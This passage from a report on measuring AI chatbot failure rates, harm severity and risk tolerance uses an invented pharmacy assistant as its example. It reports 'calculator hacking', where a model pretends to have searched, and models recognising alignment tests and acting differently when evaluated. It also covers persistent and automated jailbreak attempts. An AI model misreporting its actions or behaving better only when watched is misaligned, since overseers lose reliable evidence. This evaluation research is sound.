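Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of 11 cases. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only the categories where assuming no change was most wrong, and nobody knows before a launch which categories those will be. A team with an existing product should therefore start from its current failure rates and treat a large change that the simulation predicts as a reason to investigate.

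The simulation's advantage over challenge prompts in estimating exact rates is also less certain than it first appeared. It did better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. However, the researchers had found and corrected an error in the challenge-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they say this result should not count as confirmation. (The correction made their own method look worse.)

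The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team relying on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when its rate had tripled since GPT-5.2.

Such errors have two possible sources. Environment error arises when the simulation differs from the real product, for example because a tool responds differently. Traffic error arises when users send the new model different messages from those in the old logs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed failure rates, so any gap was environment error. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies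 to GPT-5.2's old conversations. Both used the same model and simulation, so any gap came from the traffic.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without environment error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect this error arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since corrected. In the launch forecast for GPT-5.6, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2.

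Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and asked a model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. The invented pharmacy would need a similar simulation if its assistant looked up stock or prescription records.

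Traffic error was smaller in this study but could be large elsewhere. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models at the time. The researchers now think recent conversations may be better than a long history for these estimates. But even recent logs can't show how people will use a new feature. For example, if the pharmacy's next assistant can read prescriptions, customers will ask it questions the old one never received.

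The method also has a lower limit. OpenAI says that in its experiments it could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Mode C at the invented pharmacy occurs in one conversation in 50,000, but the limit applies to messages. If each conversation contains five replies, and an affected conversation has only one unsafe reply, the rate is one in 250,000 replies, just below the limit.

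### Tests that a model can recognise

Test results are also hard to trust because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own past work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of those from simulated traffic. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

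A model that can recognise a test afterwards may not have noticed it at the time or changed its behaviour. The researchers therefore also looked at the model's written reasoning during the tests. In one group of alignment tests, which look for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in 26.8% of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Separate runs of GPT-5.2, acting as judges, also rated this awareness as having more influence on the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated traffic.

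A model that is more careful during tests will have a lower conditional failure rate there than in real use, which biases forecasts downward. Unusually hard prompts cause the opposite error. A team can't assume that the two errors will cancel out, because it rarely knows the size of either. Using real conversations as prompts reduces both errors.

OpenAI's challenge prompts forecast changes poorly, probably because OpenAI chose ones that earlier models had failed on. Evaluation awareness probably isn't the reason, since those prompts also came from real conversations. The invented pharmacy's 3,000 prompts could have both problems, because its testers aimed them at known weaknesses and wrote them by hand.

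### Public conversations for outsiders

Auditors, researchers and small companies usually can't see a large developer's private logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether these groups could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply. The resulting estimates of failure rates differed from the rates in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. The WildChat method correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can give a rough idea of which failures are common but is a weak basis for choosing between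 two similar models.

Outsiders also lack access to a model's full reasoning, which helps graders recognise faults such as deliberate deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for concealed uncertainty (presenting doubtful information as certain) grew by a factor of about three.

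Across the five models tested, the rates from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with those in real use, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they took place before that fault existed. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

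Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards. An outsider who can't reproduce those safeguards may get larger errors.

WildChat would not help the invented pharmacy much in estimating trigger shares, because users of a free general chatbot ask different questions from visitors to a pharmacy's website. But the team could search it for real questions about medicines, which would be more natural than questions written by testers, and use them to estimate the conditional failure rate. The pharmacy could then multiply that rate by a trigger share from its own customers.

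### Estimating without past traffic

The developer of an entirely new product has no logs to replay. The best substitute is usually a pilot with a limited number of closely supervised users. Even a small pilot can give good estimates of trigger shares. In 10,000 conversations, the invented pharmacy should see about 200 complaints or hostile messages, 400 dosing questions and ten customers with signs of suicidal thoughts. It should expect only about ten insulting replies, two wrong doses and, most likely, no unsafe replies to suicidal customers. So the team should take the trigger shares for modes A and B from the pilot and the conditional failure rates from larger tests. The pilot's trigger share for mode C will be only a rough estimate because it rests on about ten customers.

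The people in a pilot may not resemble later customers. Staff and volunteers tend to be patient and know what the product is for, and they may be reluctant to mention a private problem while a colleague is reading. Inviting a random sample of ordinary customers avoids much of this bias but exposes them to failures the team has not yet measured.

Similar products are another source of data. The pharmacy might use its telephone records, searches on its website or, as in the example above, its staffed chat service. These show what customers need, but customers may ask a chatbot different questions. Some will tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a pharmacist, so a trigger share from the staffed service could be too low for the most sensitive failure mode.

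When a team has no data, it has to ask experts for estimates. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes several biases that affect such estimates. Optimism leads teams to underestimate how likely failures are. Anchoring keeps later estimates close to the first number mentioned. People also give too much weight to recent or memorable incidents, and look for evidence that supports what they already believe about a system's safety. Pressure to launch makes these biases worse, because a high estimate can delay the product or require expensive safeguards, and the people making the estimate are often the ones a delay would hurt.

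Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad judgements with 64 factors that a team can check. To rate the likelihood of a biased decision, for example, the team asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the use is new, and how often such incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor raises a rating by one point on a scale from 1 to 5. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but Murphy and Matthews say the framework still needs testing in real organisations. The ratings are also of limited use for setting launch targets, because a likelihood rating of 4 is not a rate and can't go into the formula for expected harm.

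A team can apply the same idea to numbers. It can ask a pharmacist to estimate separately what share of customers will show signs of suicidal thoughts and what share of the replies to them will be unsafe, rather than how often the assistant will harm a suicidal customer. Each expert should write down an estimate before hearing the others, which limits anchoring, and should give a range. Suppose the experts put the first share between 0.05% and 0.3% and the second between 1% and 4%. Multiplying them gives 5 to 120 unsafe replies per million conversations. That range is wide, but a single figure of 20 would hide the uncertainty, and the team can use the ranges to see which of the two shares it most needs to measure.

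### People who look for failures

An encounter rate measures how often people come across a failure while using the product normally. Some users try to cause failures, perhaps to get a screenshot of the assistant insulting them or information it is supposed to withhold. They can try again after each refusal, so the average rate across all conversations is a poor predictor of whether they will succeed.

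If an attack works on 1% of attempts, the formula for repeated conversations gives someone who makes 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better because they learn from each refusal. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach over several messages, and reports the results by number of attempts allowed. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. For determined users, this measure is more informative than a failure rate per conversation.

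The team should therefore count deliberate attempts separately from ordinary encounters. Suppose 300 of the invented pharmacy's 1,000 monthly insults go to people trying to provoke them. The 700 that go to other customers matter most for a target on insults. In mode C, the people who persist may be the ones most at risk. If the assistant gives an unsafe answer to 2% of requests for dangerous information, a suicidal customer who rephrases the request ten times has about an 18% chance of receiving one. The team should test long, persistent conversations like this directly and not dismiss them as misuse.

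Past traffic is also a poor guide to future attacks. People develop new attack methods after a model's release, and once somebody publishes one that works, many others can copy it. The share of conversations that contain an attack can then rise sharply within days, even though the model and its ordinary customers haven't changed.

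## Rating the severity of each harm

The invented pharmacy's team expects 1,000 insults, 200 wrong doses and 20 unsafe replies to suicidal customers in a month of a million conversations. To find out which failure mode does the most harm, the team also has to rate how bad each one is, because an insult and a wrong dose each count as one failure.

### What a severity rating has to cover

Severity depends first on how bad the injury is and whether it can heal. A rash from the wrong medicine may clear up in a week, while liver damage can last for life. It also depends on how many people one failure reaches. Most chatbot failures reach one person, but if a care home copies a wrong dose into its instructions for staff, a single reply could harm forty residents. (The number of failures is a separate matter, which the encounter rate already covers.)

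Some people are also easier to harm than others. A dose that makes a healthy adult drowsy may be dangerous for a baby. But the team should count this vulnerability only once. Everyone affected by mode C is suicidal by definition, so its rating already reflects their vulnerability and shouldn't be raised again for it.

Finally, the rating should reflect how much the output adds to what was already available. In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST notes that harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that the system makes worse. It cites research in which language models were little more helpful than a search engine for planning biological attacks. That finding applied to the models of the time, so developers have to repeat the comparison as models improve.

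For the pharmacy, the baseline is what customers would have done without the assistant. Someone who would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist is worse off if the assistant gives them a wrong dose. Facts about overdoses are often easy to find elsewhere, so supplying them is somewhat less serious. But a suicidal customer who gets them from the assistant also misses a reply that might have led to help.

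### Severe text and severe consequences

How offensive a reply is can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. Some replies are horrible to read but do little damage, while a polite instruction such as "Take two tablets every hour" can put someone in hospital.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers: what the system can produce, how people interact with it, and its effects on society. Tests of outputs cover only the first layer, so to rate mode B, the pharmacy has to consider both how wrong a dose is and what customers will do with it.

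Graders can easily rate the wording instead of the harm, as Berlin and Swanda's annotators did when they flagged death threats that had no identifiable target. They can also overlook danger in mild language. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

### Three scales in use

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for information security, has five levels of impact. Each has a range on a 100-point scale and a single score out of 10.

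| Level | Range | Score | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Negligible |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Limited, such as minor harm to individuals |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Serious, such as significant harm that doesn't threaten life |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Severe or catastrophic, such as a death or life-threatening injury |
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | Several severe or catastrophic effects |

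The levels cover harm to individuals, organisations and the nation, so a major financial loss for the company can receive the same rating as a customer's death. A product team should rate harm to people separately. *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) adapts the scale for generative AI. It keeps the levels and scores but adds examples of harm, including loss of income and large-scale displacement of workers.

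Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes the ratings in a commercial service that detects objectionable content. The service rates text on a full scale from 0 to 7 or a shorter one that merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft's guardrail settings use four named levels: safe (no harmful material), low (mild), medium (moderate) and high (severe). The table shows how the levels apply to text about self-harm.

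| Full scale | Short scale | Name | Self-harm text at these levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | Safe | General uses of related terms, some of which depend on context |
| 2–3 | 2 | Low | 2: fiction or real experience, not extremely graphic; 3: some graphic content or judgemental opinions |
| 4–5 | 4 | Medium | 4: mockery of victims, fantasies of self-harm or explicit gore; 5: promotion of self-harm or direct instructions |
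| 6–7 | 6 | High | 6: detailed instructions for suicide; 7: glorification of suicide |

The definitions of the levels describe the text itself, although Microsoft says the level indicates how severe the consequences of showing it are. They rate glorifying suicide as more severe than giving detailed instructions for it, though the instructions may be more dangerous for someone already determined to die. One of the examples at level 3 is a plea for advice from a grieving person with thoughts of self-harm. A cheerful reply that ignored the plea could score 0, even though it would be a mode C failure. Wrong dosage advice doesn't fit any of the service's content categories, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The pharmacy could use the service to catch insults but would have to rate the other two failure modes some other way.

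Medicine has severity scales based on what happened to the patient. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) sorts medication errors into nine categories.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it |
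| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life |
| I | Death |

Categories E, F, G and I also include errors whose contribution to the outcome is uncertain. This scale suits mode B much better, though its order is debatable. A patient who needs resuscitation and then recovers fully is in category H, above a patient with permanent harm in category G. A single scale has to rank danger to life against lasting damage, so a team may prefer to record the two separately.

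People classify errors on this scale after they know the outcome, but a team setting launch targets has only the faulty reply. *What do we mean by moderate or servere harm?*, from the Welsh health board BCUHB, gives the example of a patient who receives a medicine despite a recorded allergy. The harm is moderate if the patient recovers after four or more days in hospital, and severe if the reaction causes brain damage. Before launch, the pharmacy therefore has to estimate how often a wrong dose will lead to each outcome.

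### From levels to weights

All three scales are ordinal, meaning they rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The formula for expected harm, however, needs a numerical weight for each harm. For example, a weight of 100 for wrong doses and 1 for insults means that one wrong dose does as much harm as 100 insults.

Multiplying by these weights makes 1,000 insults count as 1,000 times as bad as one. It also makes enough insults count as much as a death, which many people would reject. An organisation that rejects this can set a separate limit for each level of severity instead of adding the levels together.

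NIST's scores don't work as weights because they are semi-quantitative, a term for numbers whose meanings "are not maintained in other contexts". If the pharmacy used them as weights, five deaths would count the same as eight non-life-threatening injuries. The table applies NIST's scores and two other sets of weights to the invented example, with insults rated low, wrong doses moderate and unsafe replies to suicidal users high.

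| Failure mode | Failures a month | Harm with weights 2, 5, 8 | Harm with weights 1, 10, 100 | Harm with weights 1, 100, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 20 | 160 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, the rarest failure accounts for about 90% of the harm. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, it accounts for as much harm as wrong doses do. With NIST's scores, insults account for the most harm. All three sets of weights rank the failure modes in the same order of severity, so people who agree on that order could still disagree about which mode to fix first.

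The team can rank the failure modes without exact severity weights. Wrong doses (mode B) are ten times as common as unsafe replies to suicidal users (mode C), so mode C does more harm overall if one unsafe reply is more than ten times as bad as one wrong dose. The team may find it easier to agree on whether this severity ratio is above ten than to choose between 50 and 100. Exact weights matter more when the team calculates targets.

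One way to arrive at a weight is to combine the possible outcomes. Suppose a pharmacist estimates that of every 100 customers who receive a wrong dose, 95 come to no harm, four need treatment for temporary harm and one goes into hospital. If management considers temporary harm 500 times as bad as an insult and a hospital stay 8,000 times as bad, the average weight of a wrong dose is:

(95 × 0 + 4 × 500 + 1 × 8,000) / 100 = 100

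This result leaves out deaths. If one wrong dose in 10,000 is fatal and management gives a death a weight of 1,000,000, deaths add another 100, which doubles the result. A rare outcome can matter as much as all the common ones together, and its probability is usually the hardest to estimate. The pharmacist can supply the probabilities, but deciding how many insults equal a hospital stay is a value judgement. Management should make that judgement openly so that others can challenge it.

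### How far raters agree about harm

Raters tend to agree more about which harms are worse than about how bad they are. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four raters put categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4. Their agreement on severity was only 0.43–0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

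Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people who rated online comments reached an alpha of 0.72 for insults and 0.70 for violence, but 0.55 for dehumanising language. Raters also disagree when they use standard medical categories. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 participants sorted 27 scenarios into the nine NCC MERP categories, with a kappa of 0.61. Merging the categories into six raised kappa to 0.74, although the margins of error overlapped. Giving participants a paper or computer guide to the categories made no difference.

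When raters disagree, they are often only one level apart, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found for harm ratings across eight model releases. But if each level has 100 times the weight of the one below, a one-level disagreement changes the estimated harm by a factor of 100. Raters can also agree well overall but disagree about the most severe cases. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters had an overall alpha of 0.80, yet disagreement at the severe end of the scale exceeded 20% for one model, Pixtral 12B.

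Raw agreement percentages can be even more misleading. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, found average agreement of 91% on hate speech but a kappa of only 0.32. When few posts contain hate speech, two raters who never notice it will still agree on almost every post.

Language models rate harm more consistently than people do. Nine models in *Rating the Raters* had a higher alpha than people on every kind of harm, including 0.84 for insults. But consistent graders can share a bias. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how people and 23 models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes and found that the models avoided the top of the scale. The models' ratings of the same item also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.61 compared with 1.00 for people. A team that relied on such models could underestimate its most severe failures without seeing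 any disagreement that would reveal the problem.

For mode C, the closest evidence comes from *MHSafeEval* (2026), in which a model rated harm in counselling conversations from 1 to 5. The comparison with two human annotators counted every rating of 2 or more as harmful. The model agreed with one annotator in 87% of cases (kappa 0.33) and with the other in 80% (kappa 0.39). This shows some ability to recognise harm, but a severity weight requires the model to tell a 3 from a 5, which the comparison didn't test.

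### Raters' backgrounds

Google researchers built an early dataset for studying how safety judgements vary between people (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings of each conversation, far more than the usual three to five. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that it was unsafe. About 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

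The researchers also had a safety expert label each conversation, and five others check the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the experts rated the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd's majority did. The experts help write the rating guidelines, so they may recognise violations that others miss. But under a majority vote, a conversation could also count as safe even if 45 of the 104 raters thought it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes.

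Some of the differences are related to raters' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race or ethnicity had a clear effect only in combination with gender or with the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Treating all Asian raters, or all women, as one group could hide both effects. In *DisaBench*, raters gave their highest ratings to harms connected with their own disabilities. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found a statistically significant but weak link between political affiliation and labelling a post as a conspiracy theory (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1).

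### Combining different ratings

Suppose ten people rate how harmful an AI assistant's reply to a question about diet pills is, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight give it 1, and two who have had eating disorders give it 5. The average is 1.8, which matches nobody's rating, and calculating it treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. The median is 1, which does not reflect the ratings of the two people who know most about the danger.

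Taking the worst rating would protect them, but it lets one careless rater decide the result, and that risk grows with the number of raters. If each rater has a 5% chance of choosing the top level by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 14% with three raters and over 99% with 104. A team can instead use the worst rating to decide which cases an expert reviews, and let the expert set the final level.

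Reporting by group keeps the information that the other methods lose. Here it would show a rating of 5 among people with a history of eating disorders and 1 among everyone else, and the team could then estimate how many of its customers belong to the first group. *GRASP* (2023) offers a framework for checking whether disagreements are associated with particular groups of raters. The difficulty is getting enough raters in each group. Even the 104 raters in DICES included only 13 multiracial people, and dividing them further by age and gender leaves very few in each group. If money is short, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends having each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

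Whose rating should count most depends on the harm. Clinicians know better than a representative crowd what a wrong dose does to the body, while the targets of an insult are better judges of how much it hurts. Whichever method the team chooses, it shouldn't discard disputed cases. In *DisaBench*, 17.5% of the replies the raters agreed on were judged harmful. A fifth person then judged the 143 disputed cases and found 57 harmful, which raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%.

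### Stricter standards for minors

Developers most often set separate standards for children and teenagers. OpenAI says some risks may have "outsized or more severe impacts" on users under 18, so its policies set stricter thresholds for them on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods and services. For example, GPT-6 Astra should refuse romantic roleplay with these users and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

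OpenAI tests these rules in six categories: eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, self-harm, and a combined category that covers both age-restricted goods and services and dangerous challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and in the combined category. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on but ran its main challenge set without them, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

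A stricter standard can mean that more outputs count as failures, or that the same failure has a higher severity weight and so a lower permitted rate. OpenAI's published rules count more outputs as failures, but only when the user is known or predicted to be under 18. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules, so errors in age prediction are part of the risk.

In the invented pharmacy, the person at risk is often not the person typing. When a parent asks about a baby's medicine, a check on the user's age would miss the child. Suppose 20 of the 200 monthly wrong doses are for children, and the team gives each of these a weight of 500 instead of 100. The expected harm from mode B rises from 20,000 to 28,000, and children account for 10,000 of it despite receiving a tenth of the wrong doses. That is a good reason to split mode B and give children's doses their own target, with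 test prompts that mention the child's age only in passing.

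## Stating and recording how much risk is acceptable

Measurement can't settle whether 200 wrong doses a month is too many, because the answer depends on people's values. Two managers at the invented pharmacy could agree on that estimate, and on how many customers those errors would put in hospital, and still disagree about whether to launch. One might think quick answers in a million conversations justify a few injuries, while the other might hold a machine to a stricter standard than a pharmacist.

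NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and expects organisations to define a reasonable limit where no law or professional standard sets one. The definition fits an investor, who may lose money by accepting a risk, better than a pharmacy, where most of the people who may get hurt are customers.

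Facts can still narrow the choice. NIST says that an AI system meant to replace human work needs some human baseline, though it admits that this is hard to do systematically because machines do the work differently. Suppose the invented pharmacy's own staff give 150 wrong doses per million conversations. A limit of 100 would be an improvement, and a limit of 300 would be hard to defend. But if the assistant made most of its mistakes with children's medicines, management would still have to decide whether fewer errors overall could justify more errors with children.

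### Choosing the limit before the tests

The main reason to write the tolerance down before testing is that, once the results are in, it is tempting to pick a limit the system already meets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to state it. A company with no stated tolerance still has an implicit one, which follows from the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders find it hard to examine. A stated tolerance also lets people see whether the company weakens it in later versions.

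People who choose a limit before seeing any results may choose one that no system can meet. If that happens, the pharmacy has learned that its assistant is riskier than it is willing to accept. It can improve the assistant, stop it from answering certain questions or keep the staffed service. It can also raise the limit, but it should keep the old one on file with a written reason for the change.

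### Five ways to state a tolerance

A company can state its tolerance in several forms, which differ mainly in how much they leave open.

| Form | Example for wrong doses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "We accept only a very low risk of serious harm" | Nobody can test it |
| Cell in a risk matrix | "Unlikely and moderate: acceptable with safeguards" | One cell covers very different numbers of failures |
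| Maximum rate | At most one wrong dose in 10,000 conversations | The permitted number of failures grows with traffic |
| Harm budget | At most 100 wrong doses a month | The permitted rate changes with traffic |
| Absolute ban | The assistant never gives a wrong dose for a baby | No test can show that the rate is zero |

A sentence stating the acceptable risk is useful for board discussions and unforeseen cases, but two honest people can read "very low" as numbers a hundred times apart. The result from a matrix cell can depend on how the team divides its failures, even though it looks more exact. If "unlikely" means fewer than 50 events a month, a team with 90 wrong doses a month could split them into three failure modes of 30 each and rate each one unlikely, without making anyone safer.

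At a million conversations a month, the maximum rate and the harm budget in the table both allow 100 wrong doses. If traffic doubles, the rate allows 200 but the budget still allows 100, so the assistant has to become twice as reliable to stay within the budget. The argument for the rate is that the extra conversations also help more people and each customer faces the same risk as before, while the argument for the budget is that a company should not injure more people just because it has grown. The argument for the budget seems stronger for severe harms, but a sensible budget states the traffic it assumes and requires a review if traffic changes much.

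A single budget should also cover all the products that can cause the same harm. If the pharmacy launched three assistants and gave each its own budget of 100, its customers could receive 300 wrong doses a month.

The period also matters, because a budget of 60 unsafe replies a year would allow 30 in one month, whereas a budget of five a month would not. The pharmacy also has to record whether five is an average or a ceiling. If failures are independent and average exactly five a month, there will be more than five in about 38% of months by chance. To stay at or below five in 95% of months, the pharmacy would need an average of about 2.6 a month.

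Counting failures and recording how many injuries the team expects from them is more practical than setting a limit on injuries, such as one hospital stay a month. Management may prefer an injury limit because injuries are what it cares about, but testers see only replies, and many injured customers will never report their injuries.

A ban is easiest to enforce when it applies to something the company does. The pharmacy can check that nobody has connected the assistant to the system for ordering opioids, or that no release goes ahead while a known way of producing a dangerous answer hasn't been fixed, but it can't check that the assistant will never give a wrong dose. It could make that less likely by having the assistant refuse all questions about babies, but then a parent with a feverish baby would get no help, and the over-refusal rate would rise.

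### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists recommended outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The item on risk tolerance, Map 1.5, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST doesn't specify what form the tolerances should take, so a vague sentence would satisfy the item as well as a harm budget would.

Measure 2.6 is harder to satisfy with a vague sentence because it calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". To compare the two, a team has to express both in the same terms. It can't determine, for example, whether 200 wrong doses exceed a tolerance of "very low".

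Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. These are separate questions, since an assistant can stay within every limit and still be too unhelpful to release. Under Manage 2.1, the organisation also considers workable alternatives that don't use AI, such as the pharmacy's staffed chat service.

In Manage 1.4, NIST asks the organisation to document the residual risk to end users and to the companies that acquire the system. It defines residual risk there as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", but in *Framing Risk* it uses the definition from an ISO guide, the risk that remains after treatment. The ISO definition is safer because it clearly includes the risk left by a partly effective safeguard. If a filter catches 90% of wrong doses, a team using the first definition could argue that it has "mitigated"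 wrong doses and leave the other 10% out of the sum.

NIST places Map 1.5 before an initial go/no-go decision, and most measurement comes later. Organisations may work in a different order, but NIST's usual sequence is consistent with the advice to set limits before testing.

NIST's profile for generative AI is more specific about launches. It suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and reviewing them as part of the go/no-go policy for approving deployment. NIST links this action to three kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation, meaning false content stated with confidence; and dangerous content, which includes recommendations to self-harm. The last two cover the pharmacy's more serious failure modes. The profile also suggests asking stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable and making a plan to halt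 a system whose risk proves unacceptable. It gives no numbers for any of these actions.

NIST does set one outer limit on acceptable risk. *Framing Risk* recommends safely stopping development and deployment when severe harms are occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. Work can resume once the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. A company that followed this advice couldn't use a high risk tolerance to justify running an assistant that was seriously injuring people.

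The framework is under revision. According to a notice now accompanying NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the items on risk tolerance mentions these subjects. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the framework probably still applies to ordinary products, because NIST's main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), gives examples from health, cars and manufacturing. The draft keeps the four functions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the July 2024 version of the generative AI profile and mentions no revision to it.

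### ISO and European rules

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Unlike NIST's framework, it can be used by auditors to certify a company. It requires the organisation to set criteria for telling acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, but lets the organisation choose those criteria. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a procedure for deciding which risks to accept, and a customer would still have to ask which ones it accepts.

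NIST publishes a table that matches its own items to the standard's clauses. It pairs the risks of third-party software and data with clauses on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. So if the invented pharmacy builds on another company's model, its record should name who has to act when the model itself causes a failure.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most powerful models. It places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing these risks. The code, published in July 2025, expects them to define measurable risk tiers or other suitable acceptance criteria, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge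 the risks acceptable. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify its choice to a regulator. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine companies from 2 August 2026 for neglecting these duties.

The code doesn't require the pharmacy to set a limit on wrong doses, because it is for companies that make the largest models. The pharmacy could still use a measurable criterion with a margin.

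### How well developers state their tolerances

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents describe how a company will handle catastrophic risks, such as its AI helping someone make biological weapons. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

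They checked whether the company had set a maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The company should then turn this maximum into pairs of thresholds, one for a measure of danger and one for a measure of the safeguards. When the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguards have to reach theirs, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied every best practice found among the twelve would score 51% overall, with 75% in governance but only 28% in risk analysis and evaluation. Developers can therefore find good examples of oversight among their competitors, but very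 few of a proper risk tolerance.

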